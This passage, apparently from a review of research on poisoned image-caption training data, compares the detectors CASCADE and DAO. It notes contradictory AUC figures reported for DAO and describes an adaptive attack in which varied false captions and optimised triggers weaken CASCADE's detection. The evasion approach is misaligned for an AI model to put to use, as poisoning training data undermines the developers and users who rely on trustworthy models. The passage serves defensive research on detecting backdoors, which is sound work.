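The comparison of CASCADE with DAO as detectors is less dependable. To catch every poisoned pair, CASCADE wrongly flagged 5.8% of the clean pairs on average, and DAO 7.9%. Their average AUCs were 0.987 and 0.929. But some of DAO's figures contradict each other. For the visible patch, the paper reports that DAO caught every poisoned pair while flagging 2.06% of the clean ones, which implies an AUC of at least 0.979, but it gives 0.953. For the faint overlay, the AUC should be at least 0.967, but the paper gives 0.845. At least one figure in each case must be wrong, so the gap between DAO and CASCADE may be smaller than these averages.

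An evident weakness of CASCADE's second stage is that an attacker can vary the wording of the false captions. Chen and colleagues tested varied captions together with triggers optimised to make marked images resemble the target. With both changes, CASCADE had to flag 11.4% of the clean pairs to catch all the poison, about twice as many as before, and its AUC fell to 0.939.
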